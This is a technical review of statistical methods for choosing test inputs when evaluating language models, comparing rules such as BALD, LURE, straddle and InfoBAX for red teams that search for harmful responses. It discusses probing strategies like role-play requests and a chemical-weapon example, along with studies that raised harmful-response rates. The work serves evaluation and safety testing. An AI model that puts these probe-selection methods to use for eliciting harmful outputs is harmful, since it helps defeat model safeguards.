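Across tasks, models and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error compared with random sampling was 32%. Under random sampling, squared error falls in proportion to the number of labels, so a 32% reduction means that 100 well-chosen labels gave about the same error as 147 random ones. The reductions varied a good deal. For the 70-billion-parameter model on the subjectivity task, with no examples in its own prompt and 100 labels, a surrogate of the same size cut the error by 79%, while a 7-billion-parameter surrogate cut it by 28%.

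ASE usually did much worse than LURE in these tests, although it did better than LURE with image classifiers. A language model with 50 examples in its prompt is a cruder surrogate than an ensemble trained on 40,000 images. A crude surrogate makes LURE's choice of labels less efficient, but its errors directly affect ASE's estimate.

LURE also failed when the 70-billion-parameter model classified film reviews using examples in its prompt. With a surrogate of the same size, its squared error after 400 labels was 3.4 times that of random sampling. Wrong labels in the dataset caused this. The researchers inspected the 45 reviews on which the tested model had a log loss above 5 and found that 75% were mislabelled. Removing reviews with a loss above 3 fixed the problem.

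The weights amplified these mistakes. When the surrogate and the tested model confidently agree on an answer, the expected loss is small and the tester rarely samples that review. The researchers kept every input's sampling probability at or above a tenth of its value under random sampling, which limits the weight to about 10. A loss of 5 with a weight of 10 still adds 0.125 to an average over 400 labels, and the true average was about 0.18. Similarly, if a red team's judge wrongly flagged a response to a prompt that the surrogate rated safe, that one mistake could count as ten failures.

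Weak surrogates usually harmed the estimates less. On the subjectivity task, the 7-billion-parameter surrogate's scores had no useful correlation with the large model's actual losses (−0.025), but the estimates were about as good as with random sampling. On MMLU, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, the same surrogate answered only 42% correctly, and its estimates for the large model had up to about 30% more squared error than random sampling at 400 labels.

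A real evaluation happens only once, so a tester can't see how much the estimate would vary between runs. The researchers therefore resample the weighted losses from a single run to estimate that variation. After about 100 labels, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error about 94% of the time in most settings. A red team could use the same check to notice when its weights make the estimate unstable.

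The study shows that a rule that targets the average loss can save labels when evaluating language models. It did not test BALD, so it does not show how much worse BALD would have been.

### Answers of more than one token

The classification tasks in that study needed only one token of output (a word or part of a word), but language models normally write longer answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) adapted the LURE method to longer answers by averaging the surrogate's uncertainty over all the tokens. This version of LURE did not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks.

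They identify two faults in this measure. It counts variation in phrasing as uncertainty, even when the surrogate's possible answers all mean the same thing. Modern language models are also overconfident, so most scores fall in a narrow range and are less useful for ranking questions.

*Semantic entropy* fixes the problem of phrasing by measuring uncertainty over meanings. The surrogate answers a question several times, and the tester groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten answers mean "B" and three mean "C", the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits, however the surrogate words them.

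LURE still failed when semantic entropy replaced token uncertainty. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the weights. When the surrogate has low uncertainty about an answer and the tested model has high uncertainty, the question has a low chance of selection and a large weight. They found that these mismatches were too common for a better uncertainty score to eliminate.

Their alternative divides the pool into groups and samples at random within each group:

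1. The surrogate answers every question ten times.
2. Questions on which all ten answers agree go into one group. The tester sorts the rest by semantic entropy into four groups of equal size.
3. Each group receives labels in proportion to its size times (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75), where p is the average share of answers that agree with the most common one.
4. The tester averages the losses within each group, then combines these averages according to group size.

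This approximates *Neyman allocation*, a classical sampling method that gives more labels to groups that are large or have variable losses. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, as long as each group gets at least one label. Its weights are also much less extreme than LURE's. The square root is never more than 0.5, so the allocation formula never samples one group at more than 1.67 times the rate of another, and a surrogate that misjudges a question can't give it a weight of ten.

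With 70 labels, the method reduced squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. The savings at equal precision were as follows:

| Benchmark | Labels under random sampling | Labels with the new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning questions) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
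| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving was 22.9%. Further tests on MMLU-Redux suggest that these groups leave little room for improvement. The method's squared error was 83.7% of random sampling's, while an ideal allocation, which requires knowing how much the tested model's losses vary within each group, reached 82.8%. A tester who wants much larger savings will need better groups, and therefore a surrogate that better predicts where the tested model fails.

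All four benchmarks had answers that a program could extract and check. Liu and colleagues leave open-ended text to later work because grading errors could hide errors in the estimate. Red teams mostly deal with open-ended text, although judging each response as harmful or harmless leaves only two outcomes.

### The most uncertain point or the largest total reduction

None of the language-model experiments above compares BALD with a targeted rule. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) comes closer to doing so. It aims to map a model's strengths and weaknesses across many skills, and each query measured a whole skill, such as factoring polynomials, by giving the model about a hundred problems.

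A language model wrote 8,529 problems covering 78 mathematical skills. The researchers turned the description of each skill into a point on a two-dimensional map, where similar skills should lie close together, and used a Gaussian process to predict a model's score at any point. They compared two rules for choosing the next skill:

- ALM picks the skill whose predicted score has the largest variance. For a Gaussian process with constant noise, this is the same choice as BALD.
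- ALC picks the skill whose measurement would most reduce the variance across all the remaining skills.

The first test compared ALC and ALM on an artificial problem, a fading wave on the interval from 0 to 1. The surrogate started with two of 32 candidate points, all with noisy values. Over 200 repetitions, with accuracy measured at 1,000 evenly spaced points, ALC reduced both prediction error and uncertainty faster than ALM.

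The experiment on mathematical skills used the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini and divided the 78 skills equally between a pool and a test set. The surrogate again started with two measured skills. Prediction error on the 39 test skills fell similarly under both rules, while uncertainty fell faster under ALC. Results for other models were similar.

The faster fall in uncertainty is weak evidence for ALC. The variance of a Gaussian process with fixed settings depends on which points the tester measured, not on their scores, so a rule that minimizes variance will reduce uncertainty quickly. Prediction error is the fairer test, and the rules had about equal error on real skills.

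The tie is also weak evidence for BALD. With only 39 skills in the pool, either rule soon measures a large part of it, and there are few outliers for BALD to select. The map may also have predicted the scores poorly. O3-mini solved 97% of the abstract algebra problems but only 50% of those on exponential and logarithmic equations, although both belong to algebra. If neighbouring skills have very different scores, choosing points that are informative about their neighbours helps little.

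### What the tester pays for

Most of these methods assume that correct answers are expensive and that the tested model's outputs are already available. In red teaming, each query pays for the output and for judging it:

| | Usual active testing | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| What a query costs | The correct answer, often from an expert | The tested model's response and the judge's verdict |
| What the tester knows beforehand | The tested model's output on every input | The prompt, and often the right behaviour, such as refusing |
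| What the surrogate predicts | The correct answer | The verdict on the tested model's response |

The usual expected-loss rule therefore doesn't apply directly. With a pool of 100,000 prompts and a budget of 1,000 queries, the tester would need 100,000 responses from the tested model before choosing the first prompt to label. XWED and ASE need those responses too. A red team can avoid this by training its surrogate to predict verdicts from prompts, as in the query loop described at the start. ASE is then the average predicted chance of harm. But this gives the surrogate more to learn. Kossen and colleagues prefer to have it predict only the correct answers, because the tester already knows the tested model's output and how to calculate the loss.

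*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* includes two experiments that come closer to a red team's constraints. One chose inputs using the surrogate's predictions in place of the tested model's. For log loss, this means sampling in proportion to the entropy of the surrogate's prediction, including the part due to chance that BALD would subtract. This still worked well, and it required running the tested model only on the chosen inputs.

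In the other experiment, the tester was assumed to have all the correct answers already and to want to avoid running the tested model. The researchers sampled more heavily from questions that the surrogate itself got wrong or did badly on. This beat random sampling on three of the four tasks and roughly matched it on the fourth, financial news. A red team often knows the right behaviour in advance, so it could run a small model on the whole pool and sample more of the prompts on which that model misbehaves. This makes sense only with a cheap judge, because the small model's responses would all have to be judged too. The group-based method of Liu and colleagues has a similar cost, because the surrogate would have to answer each prompt ten times and the judge would have to grade every answer. These methods also estimate an average, which is of limited use when failures are so rare that the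 whole budget may not find one.

The difference in costs also changes what makes a good surrogate. In ordinary active testing, the surrogate should make different mistakes from the tested model, because it can't help find mistakes that it shares. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, was an efficient surrogate for Llama models on MMLU, partly because it comes from a different family, according to the researchers. A red team that uses another language model as a stand-in for the tested model probably wants one that misbehaves on the same prompts. An earlier or smaller version of the tested model could be a good choice, unless the developer has since fixed the failures that the two would have shared.

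## Which rule suits a red team that wants to find or map failures?

The best rule depends on the team's goal. A team that needs one harmful response should send the probe most likely to produce one. Teams need a different rule for each of three other goals: finding the worst failure, finding many kinds of failure, and mapping where safe behaviour ends. BALD is a poor match for most of these goals because its score doesn't distinguish probes likely to produce harmful responses from those likely to produce safe ones.

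### What a red team might be looking for

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* distinguishes estimating an overall failure rate, which is the goal of active testing, from finding the prompts that fail. A team can know that 2% of prompts fail without knowing which ones.

Red teams can also differ in what they want to discover. *ProbeLLM (2026)* treats single failures as weak evidence about what is wrong with a model, and looks instead for *failure modes*, patterns of failure that recur across related inputs. A developer repairing the model needs a list of these modes, while one deciding whether to release it may care more about the single worst response.

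A red team that wants to map failures needs to know which side of the safety threshold each prompt falls on, but not how far it is from the threshold. *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning (2020)*, a paper on teaching robots from few trials, notes that learning where a score crosses a threshold is a different objective from learning all the scores well or finding the highest score.

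### Three probes, three choices

In the following example, the judge gives each response a harm score, which can be any number, and a score above 0 counts as a failure. The surrogate is a Gaussian process that predicts each probe's underlying score with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The judge's scores vary around the underlying score with a standard deviation of 0.5. The team is choosing between three probes:

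- a role-play request, very similar to several that have already drawn harmful responses
- a question about medicine doses, which could go either way
- a request in an invented language, which is probably harmless but unlike anything the team has tried

With noise of variance s², the BALD score is

BALD = ½ log₂ (1 + σ²/s²)

The other two columns of scores come from rules explained below.

| Probe | Mean | Standard deviation | BALD (bits) | Straddle score | Probability of failure |
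|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.60 | almost 1 |
| Medicine doses | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Invented language | −3 | 1.5 | 1.66 | −0.06 | 0.02 |

Probability of failure picks the role-play request, which is best for a team that needs a harmful response now. The straddle rule picks the question about medicine doses, which is best for a team that wants to know where safe behaviour ends. BALD picks the invented-language prompt, which is best for a team that wants to learn as much as possible about the scores, including how harmless the harmless prompts are.

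The mean does not appear in the BALD formula, and past results do not affect a Gaussian process's variance, as *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models (2026)* also notes. If the surrogate's settings and the noise level are fixed, a BALD team could therefore list all its probes before sending the first one. The list would be the same whether the model being tested refuses everything or complies with everything.

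### Finding one failure

The simplest targeted rule sends the probe with the highest probability of failure. For a threshold t, this is

P(failure) = Φ((μ − t)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The role-play request's mean is eight standard deviations above the threshold, so its failure is practically certain. The invented language's mean is two standard deviations below, which leaves a chance of about 2%.

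These probabilities describe the underlying score. The judge's scores are noisy, so the chance that the next response scores above 0 is slightly different. Replacing σ with √(σ² + s²) gives 0.94 for the role-play, 0.50 for the doses and 0.03 for the invented language, which leaves the order unchanged.

This rule suits a team that will stop at the first failure, for example because it only has to show that a safeguard can be broken. It is less suitable for a team that keeps probing, because a nearly certain verdict adds almost no information to the surrogate. The role-play request, for instance, yields only 0.03 bits.

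### Finding the worst failure

A team looking for the most harmful response can use *expected improvement*, which is the average amount by which a probe's score would exceed a bar b, counting zero when it falls short:

EI = average of max(score − b, 0) = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The bar is normally the highest score found so far, and the choice of probe changes as it rises:

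| Highest score so far | Role-play | Medicine doses | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0042 | 0.0018 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 0.000004 | 0.00017 |

With the bar at 0, the role-play request is the best choice. Once the team has seen a score of 1, the role-play request is very unlikely to beat it, and the question about doses becomes the best choice. With the bar at 2, only the invented language has a realistic chance of beating it, so expected improvement and BALD choose the same probe. Uncertain probes are therefore more useful to a team that already has bad failures and wants a worse one. The surrogate's estimate of σ also matters more when the bar is high, because the choice then depends on the far tail of its predictions.

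### Finding many kinds of failure

A team that keeps sending the probe most likely to elicit a failure can collect the same failure over and over. For example, suppose a pool has ten clusters of 1,000 prompts, and the team thinks each cluster has a 30% chance of being vulnerable, independently of the others. Prompts in a vulnerable cluster draw a harmful response 90% of the time, and prompts in the other clusters never do.

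At the start, every prompt has a 27% chance of failure. A harmless verdict lowers the chance for the rest of that cluster to about 4%, so the team tries another cluster, but a harmful verdict raises it to 90%, so the team keeps querying the same one. The first failure typically takes about four queries. After 100 queries, the team has nearly 90 failures, all from one cluster, although three clusters are vulnerable on average. Sending two prompts to every cluster would have used 20 queries and had a 99% chance of finding each vulnerable cluster.

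BALD does well here because everything the surrogate has to learn is relevant, unlike in the example with 101 clusters. An untested cluster scores 0.70 bits, a cluster with one harmless verdict scores 0.21, and a cluster known to be vulnerable scores zero. A team using BALD would try every cluster once, go back to those with harmless verdicts, and find nearly all the vulnerable clusters within 20 queries.

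One way to get variety from a targeted rule is to penalize repetition. Lee and colleagues choose the next prompt by applying expected improvement to

harm score − λ × Self-BLEU

Self-BLEU measures how many words and word pairs each prompt in a set shares with the others. Here the set is the successful prompts so far plus the new candidate. The search raises the weight λ by 1% at each step while the successful prompts are too repetitive, and lowers it once they are comfortably varied.

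They also cap the harm part of the bar at the failure threshold. Without the penalty, this cap would keep the bar at 0 after the first failure, as in the top row of the table above, so the rule would keep favouring probable failures instead of searching for the worst one. This fits their goal of finding as many varied failures as possible. But the penalty only compares wording, so it would treat two prompts with no words in common as different even if they exploit the same weakness.

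In ProEval, Huang and colleagues use uncertainty to get variety, but only among probes that might fail. Their rule first keeps the probes for which

μ + βσ ≥ t

and then picks the one with the largest variance. The setting β controls how likely a failure must be. At β = 0, a probe needs at least a 50% chance of failure. In the three-probe example, this setting alone decides the outcome:

| β | Probes that qualify | Choice |
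|---|---|---|
| −1 | Role-play | Role-play |
| 0 | Role-play, medicine doses | Medicine doses |
| 2 | All three | Invented language |

A generous setting therefore turns the rule back into BALD, so a team that adopts it has to choose β with care.

Huang and colleagues ran into the repetition problem when they used likely failures as examples for generating new test questions. If the examples were about counting apples, the new questions tended to be too. To counter this, they choose the topic separately, scoring each topic by its record of failures plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried. In tests with maths and reasoning questions, their methods found failures at about two to five times the rate of other generation methods, with better variety. A failure in these tests was a wrong answer, so the results don't show how well the approach finds harmful responses.

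### Mapping the boundary

The straddle rule looks for probes that are both uncertain and close to the threshold:

straddle = 1.96σ − |μ − t|

About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. A negative score means the threshold is outside this range, so the surrogate already predicts with fairly high confidence which side the probe is on. The invented language scores −0.06 despite its large uncertainty, because even a result 1.96 standard deviations above the mean would be harmless.

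The rule comes from Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, who wanted to find which settings of seven cosmological parameters fit observations of the early universe. Each setting took about three minutes to simulate. They first tested several rules on artificial functions, counting the queries needed to place 99% of test points on the correct side of the threshold, or 95% for the function with four inputs:

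| Function | Random choice | Largest variance | Straddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, two inputs | 617 | 207 | 106 |
| Discontinuous, two inputs | 7,727 | 4,306 | 963 |
| Smooth, four inputs | 6,254 | 2,320 | 1,265 |

Because the noise was constant, the largest-variance rule is equivalent to BALD. The experiment therefore compares BALD directly with a boundary rule, the straddle rule, though not on a language model. BALD needed 1.8 to 4.5 times as many queries as the straddle rule but still did much better than random choice. It spread its queries evenly over the whole space, including areas far from the threshold.

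A rule that ignored variance and chose the points whose side of the boundary was most in doubt did worse. It failed to reach 99% within 10,000 queries on the smooth function with two inputs. Once it had found one point on the boundary, it kept choosing points nearby. A red team that always sends the probe with a predicted failure chance closest to 50% could get stuck in the same way.

The functions in these tests had at most four inputs, and the researchers could query any point. Prompt embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and a small change in wording can move a prompt across the boundary. A red team's savings could therefore be quite different.

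Later work on this problem is called *level-set estimation*. According to *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation (2019)*, Gotovos and colleagues built on the straddle work in 2013 and proved bounds on how quickly the error shrinks. Their approach gives each point a confidence interval and classifies the point as above the threshold, below it or undecided. With intervals of 1.96 standard deviations, the role-play request is above, the invented language is below, and only the question about doses needs another query.

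The number 1.96 is a convention, and a team whose surrogate is overconfident might dismiss a probe too early. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms (2024)* replaces 1.96 with a random number in each round, the square root of a draw from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. This number is usually a little over 1. In the example, the invented language overtakes the medicine doses when the number is above 3, which happens in about 1% of rounds, so the team occasionally checks a probe that it would otherwise never send.

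A boundary map helps a developer decide which requests a filter should block. But mapping the boundary is a poor way to collect serious failures, because the rule avoids clearly harmful probes for the same reason it avoids clearly safe ones.

### Information about the answer itself

Some goals don't fit any of these formulas. A team might want the ten most harmful prompts in its pool, or the complete list of prompts that fail. Both are easy to compute from the scores of every prompt, but getting all the scores would mean running the whole pool.

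Neiswanger, Wang and Ermon (2021), in *Bayesian Algorithm Execution*, propose a general method for such cases, called InfoBAX. The tester writes down an algorithm that would produce the answer if queries were free, such as "score every prompt and list those above 0". InfoBAX then picks the query that gives the most information about the algorithm's output O:

InfoBAX(x) = H(y | x) − average over O of H(y | x, O)

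This is the second form of the BALD score with O in place of θ. The tester estimates it as follows:

1. Draw a plausible set of scores for the whole pool from the surrogate.
2. Run the algorithm on those scores, without querying the tested model, and record the output.
3. Repeat many times to get a range of plausible outputs.
4. For each candidate probe, calculate how much less uncertain its result would be, on average, if the output were known.

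If the output is the list of failing prompts and the three probes are independent, their scores compare with BALD like this:

| Probe | Information about the underlying score, as in BALD (bits) | Information about whether the score is above 0 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.03 | practically 0 |
| Medicine doses | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Invented language | 1.66 | 0.11 |

Only 0.11 of the invented language's 1.66 bits concern whether it fails, and the rest concern how harmless it is. InfoBAX and the straddle rule both pick the question about doses, but InfoBAX doesn't need a formula designed for boundaries. A team that wanted the ten worst prompts could keep InfoBAX and change only the algorithm it is given.

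Neiswanger and colleagues compared InfoBAX with random choice and with choosing the largest variance. One task was to find the route with the lowest total weight through a network whose link weights were unknown. InfoBAX found the correct route in all three networks, with 5 to 547 times fewer queries than the standard algorithm would have used. Neither other rule recovered the route, even with significantly more queries. Choosing the largest variance gave information about weights across the whole network, including links that no sensible route would use.

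They also warn against the shortcut of seeking information about every step of the algorithm instead of its output. Some steps may not affect the answer, so the tester can waste queries on them. For a red team, the shortcut would remove the entire benefit, because an algorithm that lists failing prompts has to look up every score in the pool. Information about its steps is therefore information about all the scores, which is what BALD measures.

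The main drawback is computation, because the team has to draw scores for the whole pool many times and repeat the process as verdicts arrive. With a million prompts, it might have to work with a smaller sample of the pool. The draws also come from the surrogate, so a failure that has zero probability under the surrogate will not appear in any draw.

### Bayesian red teaming in 2023

Lee and colleagues' work is the best-known use of an acquisition rule to red team language models. Their surrogate predicted harm scores from sentence embeddings. The search started with 50 random prompts and then chose more in batches of ten. The chatbots they tested, such as the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot, are far weaker than current models.

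The threefold improvement over the baselines came from a version that reworded prompts as well as selecting them. On the pool of a million utterances written by a language model, 39.1% of that version's queries drew an offensive response, compared with 12.0% for the best baseline. The version that only selected prompts reached 10.3%, compared with 0.8% for random choice, or about 2,060 offensive responses instead of 160 over 20,000 queries.

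The improvement from selection varied between pools. On another machine-written pool, selection with the surrogate raised the rate from 4.2% to 11.4%, but sending the prompts that a classifier rated most offensive reached 41.5%. Adding this offensiveness rating to the surrogate's inputs, with the same acquisition rule, raised its rate to 52.5%. On a pool of conversations written to provoke chatbots, the surrogate with the rating reached 57.5% and ranking by the rating alone reached 57.2%. The surrogate's inputs can therefore matter a great deal, and a red team should try a simple ranking before building anything more complicated.

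A search for high scores can also find responses that the classifier wrongly scores as failures. Lee and colleagues asked human raters to check 500 of the prompts that the rewording version had sent to BlenderBot. The classifier had flagged 224 of the responses as offensive, and the raters agreed on 131, or 58%. Agreement was lower for two baselines, at 38% and 28%, so the search had not made the problem worse. Still, a team that relied on the classifier alone would have greatly overstated the number of failures it found.

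The baselines were random choice, the ranking by offensiveness and two methods that generated new prompts. None of them chose prompts by uncertainty alone, so the study shows that a targeted rule can beat these baselines but gives no evidence about how BALD would have done with the same surrogate.

### Recent studies and the missing comparison

Newer studies of adaptive testing leave the same gap. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) tested rules for choosing which tasks to give an AI agent that handles airline bookings. They used 824 recorded attempts at 70 tasks and scored each task's impact from 1 to 5, with 5 for irreversible actions. Their rule is a form of *Thompson sampling*. For each task, it draws a failure rate from the posterior and multiplies it by the impact score, then picks the task with the highest result. Tasks with uncertain failure rates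 sometimes get a high draw, so the team still tests them occasionally.

With 50 attempts, the rule found 86.1% of the impact-weighted failures that a tester with perfect foresight could have found, while spreading attempts evenly over the tasks found 24.9%. A simpler rule, which usually picked the task with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, reached 82.1%, so most of the gain came from targeting serious, frequent failures. Sampling from the posterior helped more at 300 attempts, where it reached about 90% and the simpler rule reached 82.5%.

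This study's measure of success counts every failed attempt in full, even if the same task has already failed ten times, so a rule can score well by repeatedly choosing a few unreliable tasks. A red team that wants a varied list of failures would need a different measure. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also did not test a rule based only on uncertainty.

The closest comparison on language models is by Afkanpour and colleagues, on mathematical skills, but neither of the rules they compared was designed to find failures. To find the skills at which a model excels, they suggest a different rule that ranks each skill by an optimistic estimate of the model's score. A red team looking for failures could rank skills by a pessimistic estimate instead.

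No published experiment appears to compare BALD with a targeted rule for red teaming a language model, although a limited search could have missed one. The case against BALD therefore rests on the formulas and on experiments with other tasks. A fair test would give both rules the same surrogate, pool and budget, and score them separately on each goal, because BALD might be bad at finding the worst response but good at finding new kinds of failure.

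The test would also need a model whose behaviour varies from prompt to prompt. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior (2025)* compared adaptive rules with an even spread of repeated runs. On AI agent benchmarks, the better adaptive rule needed 43 to 44% fewer responses for the same kind of estimate. On JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, adaptive rules had little advantage because the tested model treated nearly all the prompts alike.

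## Are rare and severe failures overlooked?

BALD tends to miss failures to which the surrogate assigns a very low probability, however harmful they would be. Removing irrelevant prompts from the pool would not help, because the score depends on how probable each verdict is and doesn't account for its consequences. Methods designed for rare failures do better, but most need near misses or patterns that point towards the failures.

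### The entropy ceiling

A BALD score can't exceed the entropy of the predicted verdict. If the surrogate gives a probe a 0.001 chance of a harmful response, the entropy is

−(0.001 log₂ 0.001 + 0.999 log₂ 0.999) = 0.0114 bits

A probe reaches this ceiling only if every setting of the surrogate's parameters gives a probability of harm of either 0 or 1, and the settings that give 1 hold 0.1% of the posterior. If the posterior is evenly split, the score can reach 1 bit, almost 88 times as much.

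Suppose one probe asks for help with a chemical weapon, and the surrogate predicts that the tested model will almost certainly refuse. Another asks for a joke that may turn out slightly rude, and the surrogate's plausible parameter settings give conflicting predictions about whether it will. BALD picks the joke. In a small pool, it would eventually reach the weapon request, because each verdict on an ambiguous prompt reduces the disagreement, but in a pool with thousands of unrelated ambiguous prompts, the budget would run out first.

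The ceiling on a probe's BALD score depends on the surrogate's prediction, which may be wrong. A surrogate trained only on refusals of weapon requests will predict more refusals, and BALD will then rarely select probes that test that prediction. Numerical harm scores remove the ceiling, but with a Gaussian process, the BALD score still doesn't depend on whether the predicted harm is high or low.

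EPIG has the same problem. A probe's information about a target verdict can't exceed the entropy of that verdict. Suppose half of the target prompts are like the weapon request and half are like the joke. A probe that settled every weapon verdict and no joke verdict would have an EPIG score of at most 0.0057 bits, while one that settled every joke verdict could score 0.5 bits. Both kinds of prompt are relevant, but EPIG gives equal weight to a bit of information about either.

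### Weighting by consequences

One remedy is to multiply by the harm, as XWED does when it weights each label's share of the disagreement by the loss. If a harmless response costs nothing and a weapon failure is 1,000 times as bad as a rude joke, the order reverses:

| Probe | Chance of failure | Highest BALD score (bits) | Harm of a failure | Score weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude joke | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
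| Chemical weapon | 0.001 | 0.0114 | 1,000 | 9.97 |

The weapon request comes first if its failure is more than about 50 times as bad. The team has to judge how many times worse it is, because verdicts can't measure the consequences of a failure.

A team can also ask what each verdict would change. Suppose that fixing either failure imposes a burden equal to 2 units of harm. The team would not fix a rude joke that does 1 unit of harm, so the verdict on the joke is worth nothing, even though it gives a full bit of information. The team would fix a weapon failure that does 1,000 units of harm. If the weapon probe either always fails or never does, one query has a 0.001 chance of revealing a failure whose repair prevents a net 998 units of harm, so the query is worth about 1 unit.

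Both calculations depend heavily on the small probability. If the chance of a weapon failure is really 0.00001, its weighted score drops from 9.97 to 0.17, and the joke ranks first again. Surrogates are least reliable at such small probabilities because they have been trained on few such failures or none, so a team that weights by harm also needs a way to estimate small probabilities.

### How many random probes a rare failure takes

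At a failure rate of 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 random probes for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Measuring the rate takes many more. For a small rate α, the number of random probes needed for a relative standard error of δ is roughly

1/(δ² × α)

With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, that is 100,000 probes.

A failure rate of 0.1% could mean that one prompt in 1,000 fails every time, or that every prompt fails once in 1,000 attempts. Random sampling takes equally long to find a failure in either case. To find one faster, a team has to search among prompts in the first case and among responses to the same prompt in the second.

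### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* means drawing from a distribution Q that produces more failures than the real distribution P, then correcting for the difference:

estimated rate = average over queries of (1 if the response is harmful, otherwise 0) × P(x)/Q(x)

The LURE weights apply the same idea to a finite pool. Here too, every possible failure needs some chance of selection, and the ideal Q depends on failure rates that the team doesn't know in advance.

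Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts fail, and all of them belong to one known cluster of 1,000 prompts. The team sends half its queries to the cluster and half to the rest of the pool. Because the cluster is 1% of the pool but gets 50% of the queries, each failure found there counts as 0.02 of a failure. With 1,000 queries, the team finds about 50 failures, which together count as 1. Dividing by the 1,000 queries gives the correct failure rate of 0.1%. Random sampling would need about 53,000 queries to be as precise.

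Suppose ten of the 100 failures are scattered outside the cluster. The advantage over random sampling falls from a factor of 53 to less than 5. In 95% of runs, the team finds none of the ten, and its estimate averages 0.09%. In most of the other runs, it finds one, which counts as 1.98 failures, and the estimate rises to about 0.29%.

In practice the team has to discover where the failures are. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* for school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. They counted a failure when the most common of several answers was wrong. They began with random versions of each problem, then over ten rounds raised the probability of names and numbers that appeared in failures. They also kept 10 to 50% of the final sampling distribution random, which limits the weights.

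The largest reported saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem where 81% of the failures involved one number. Most savings were much smaller, though usually more than a factor of two. There was almost no saving on another problem, where the same model's failures were more common and more spread out.

The method learns only from failures, so a round without any leaves the sampling distribution unchanged. With a failure rate of 0.1% and 500 queries in the first round, there is a 61% chance that the round finds no failures.

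In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to responses. They made an unsafe version of the tested model by shifting its internal activations, sampled responses from it, and weighted each harmful response by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the unsafe version. Their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

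Failures this rare can matter even for a model that appears safe. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. The method's drawback is that it requires the model's weights.

### Methods from reliability engineering

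Engineers have a similar problem when they use slow simulations to estimate how often a structure will fail. *Sequential design of computer experiments* (Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a 0.2% failure rate and a simulation that takes a minute. Estimating that rate to within 10% by random sampling would take 50,000 runs, or about 35 days.

The best-known alternative is *AK-MCS* (Echard, Gayton and Lemaire, 2011), which applies the usual query loop to a large random sample of inputs from real conditions. At each step, it simulates the input whose side of the failure threshold is most in doubt. It estimates the failure rate from a Gaussian process's predictions for the whole sample, as in ASE.

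In Bryan and colleagues' tests, the rule of choosing the most uncertain input got stuck near a single boundary point. It has worked better in engineering, perhaps because engineering simulators have no noise, so one run removes all uncertainty about an input.

*Stepwise uncertainty reduction*, or SUR, looks at the effect on the whole sample. For each candidate, the tester considers the results it might give, updates the model for each one, and adds up the doubt that would remain. In one version, the tester picks the candidate with the lowest value of

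SUR(x) = average over possible results of the mean of min(p, 1 − p) across the sample

Here p is an input's updated probability of failure, so min(p, 1 − p) is the chance of putting that input on the wrong side of the threshold. Common conditions affect the score more than unusual ones because the sample comes from the real distribution. The score also measures only uncertainty about which inputs fail.

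Bect and colleagues compared the rules on a standard test problem with two inputs, four ways to fail and a failure rate of about 0.4%. Each method started with ten runs and a sample of 30,000 inputs. The table gives the average number of further runs before the estimate stayed within a given distance of the sample's true failure rate:

| Rule | Within 10% | Within 3% | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
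| SUR (best version) | 16.1 | 25.7 | 36.0 |
| Echard and colleagues' rule | 21.0 | 29.2 | 36.4 |
| Nearly even spread | 21.7 | 52.4 | 79.5 |

The evenly spread runs came from a third rule, with a setting that made it largely ignore the threshold. That version is the closest in this comparison to BALD, which also spreads its queries when the surrogate is a Gaussian process. Targeting saved few or no runs when estimates were rough, but more than half when they had to be precise. After 200 runs, 17% of the evenly spread attempts still hadn't come within 1%. All three rules needed far fewer runs than the 30,000 needed to simulate the whole sample, so most of the saving came from the surrogate.

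A smaller experiment gave a similar result. *Estimating a probability of failure with the convex order in computer experiments* (2019) compared 30-run designs on a problem with a 4.6% failure rate. Targeted and untargeted designs both estimated the rate well, but the untargeted design left a much wider range of uncertainty.

If one input in a million causes a failure, a random sample of 30,000 inputs would probably contain no failures. The survey *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) describes variants of Echard and colleagues' method that replace the random sample with importance sampling or with *subset simulation*, which finds rare failures by first finding milder ones.

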